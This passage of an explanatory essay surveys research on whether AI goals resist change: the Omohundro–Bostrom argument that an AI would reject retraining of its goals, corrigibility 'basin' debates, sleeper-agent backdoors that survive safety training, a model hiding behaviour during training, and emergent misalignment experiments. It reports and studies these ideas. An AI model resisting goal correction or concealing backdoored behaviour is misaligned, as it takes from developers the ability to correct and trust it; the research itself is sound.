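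A quantiliser is also unlikely to find solutions that the base distribution almost never produces, so it is of little use when the aim is a discovery that no person would make. It suits tasks where the best of many ordinary attempts is good enough.

### Judging new goals by the old ones

In all these cases, the AI's goal stays fixed, but its developers might want to give it a better one. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable AI would usually resist this, and Bostrom later developed the same argument.

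Suppose an AI's goal is to make paper clips, and it predicts that it will make 100 if it keeps this goal. If its developers changed its goal to making stamps, it would make 100 stamps and no paper clips. The AI evaluates the change before it happens, while it still counts only paper clips, so it judges the change to be worse. An AI that started with stamps would reject the opposite change for the same reason.

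An AI in this position is like the climber whose gauge reads no higher than 5. It can examine the alternative and predict its results accurately, but those results are no better by its own measure. More intelligence does not help, because the AI has made no factual mistake. Salib's argument that an AI might decline to build a successor relies on the same comparison.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An AI might adopt a goal of keeping its promises, for example, if others could inspect its goals and would then trade with it. It would accept that change because it expects the change to lead to more paper clips.

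If the argument is right, an early mistake in an AI's goals could become permanent once the AI was powerful enough to prevent changes. A weaker AI might judge a change to be bad but be unable to stop its developers from retraining it. The argument also requires the AI to have definite goals that it applies to its own future. It is not clear that present language models have such goals, because their behaviour varies with the prompt and some further training can change it a great deal.

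An AI could also have a goal that refers to what people want. If it aims to do what its developers intend but is unsure what that is, a correction gives it useful information. It might then accept the correction because doing so serves its current goal.

### A basin around corrigibility

This possibility is the basis of a more hopeful view. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as an AI's tendency to let humans change its values. It answers the complaint that researchers will call an AI dangerous whatever it does, since an AI that resists change can't be corrected and one that accepts change can easily be turned evil. Both dangers are real, but if developers can't be sure they got the values right the first time, an AI that resists change takes away their chance to correct those values.

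*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. An agent with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences will generally build successors with the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible agent would prefer its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences, even if it understands them imperfectly, so each generation could correct some of the previous one's errors.

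In a simple model, corrections remove 30 per cent of the error in each version of an AI, and the next version then adds 1 unit of new error. Starting from 10, the error falls to 8, then to 6.6, and settles near 3.3. If it starts at 1, it rises to about the same level. Without corrections, the error would rise by 1 with every version. A good solution, like a bad one, could therefore be stable because the AI itself helps to preserve it.

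The model assumes that someone finds the errors. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) objects that the idea is essentially an abstract description of how engineers improve a design by testing it, understanding the problems and fixing them. An engineer who misunderstands a problem may not fix it, whereas a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom unaided. Corrigibility stops the AI from interfering with the engineers' work but doesn't ensure that the work succeeds.

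Another objection is that an AI might be stable against most errors but not all. People can correct an AI that misunderstands which tasks they want done, but one that misunderstands when it should accept correction may reject the instruction that would fix the problem, and the error can grow. The supposed basin would then be a saddle point, where the AI returns after a push in most directions but slides away in one. How much this matters depends on whether training and self-modification ever push the AI in that direction, which nobody has measured.

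### Whether training can undo a bad solution

Experiments can test the simpler question of how persistent a bad behaviour is once training has produced it. Researchers choose what to train in these experiments, so the results do not show whether an AI would defend its goals.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024. They trained language models to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code, when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

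Such a behaviour need not be at a local optimum. If the trigger never appears during safety training, the training has almost no slope to follow, as with actions that a policy never tries. A capable model might also prevent training from correcting a behaviour by not showing it during training.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar later experiments on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Whether training removed the hidden behaviour depended on the model, the optimiser used to instil the behaviour and whether that earlier training had included written reasoning. In some cases these factors had the opposite effect to the one found in the 2024 study. Training a model to talk like a pirate could remove the behaviour, although the two have no obvious connection. The researchers predict that this would also have worked on the original models, but do not claim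 that the earlier study was wrong.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) supports the explanation based on missing signals. Its method trains a model using the model's own judgement of whether its answers are ethical. The method failed to correct a sleeper agent while the harmful behaviour was dormant, but succeeded once the behaviour was active.

### Broad and narrow misbehaviour

Training can also produce bad behaviour without any trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained further on examples of insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is puzzling because the model could have fitted the examples by changing only how it writes code.

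Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated in 2025 and 2026 why models learn the broad solution instead of the narrow one. They obtained a model that gave bad advice only on medicine by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted towards giving bad answers in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the broad solution as more efficient, because it reaches a low loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, because small disturbances to those weights damage it less. It may simply be easier to change a model to give bad advice in general than to give bad advice only about medicine.

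Without the penalty, the narrow solution was not a local optimum, because training could leave it by following the slope.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could end at a better local minimum. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the step size rose and fell during each run. A run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects might have reached a different minimum. They found no convincing example, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested on more questions. But they used one model and one set of examples, and started every run from the same weights. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum.

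The examples themselves make a large difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average by rewriting some of the training examples in a new format while keeping their content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into computer code and insecure code into advice. They also found that fine-tuned models misbehave most on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from those examples and harmfulness.

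These models don't all seem to reach the same bad solution. Researchers can describe the internal change that goes with misalignment as a direction, and compare directions on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse, so a repair developed for one bad solution may fail on another.

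Broad misalignment is also not always hard to undo. In *Emergent Alignment*, further training restored good behaviour from every stage of misalignment tested. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, most of the benefit of safety training survived later training for helpfulness. For example, if an agent's safety score were 40 after helpfulness training alone, 80 after safety training alone and 70 after safety followed by helpfulness, three quarters of the gain would have survived. Agents trained in the reverse order ended up much like those with safety training alone, so the result doesn't mean that whatever a model learns first always lasts.

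A model can seem to have settled into a good solution that further training cannot disturb because of an accident in its training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.
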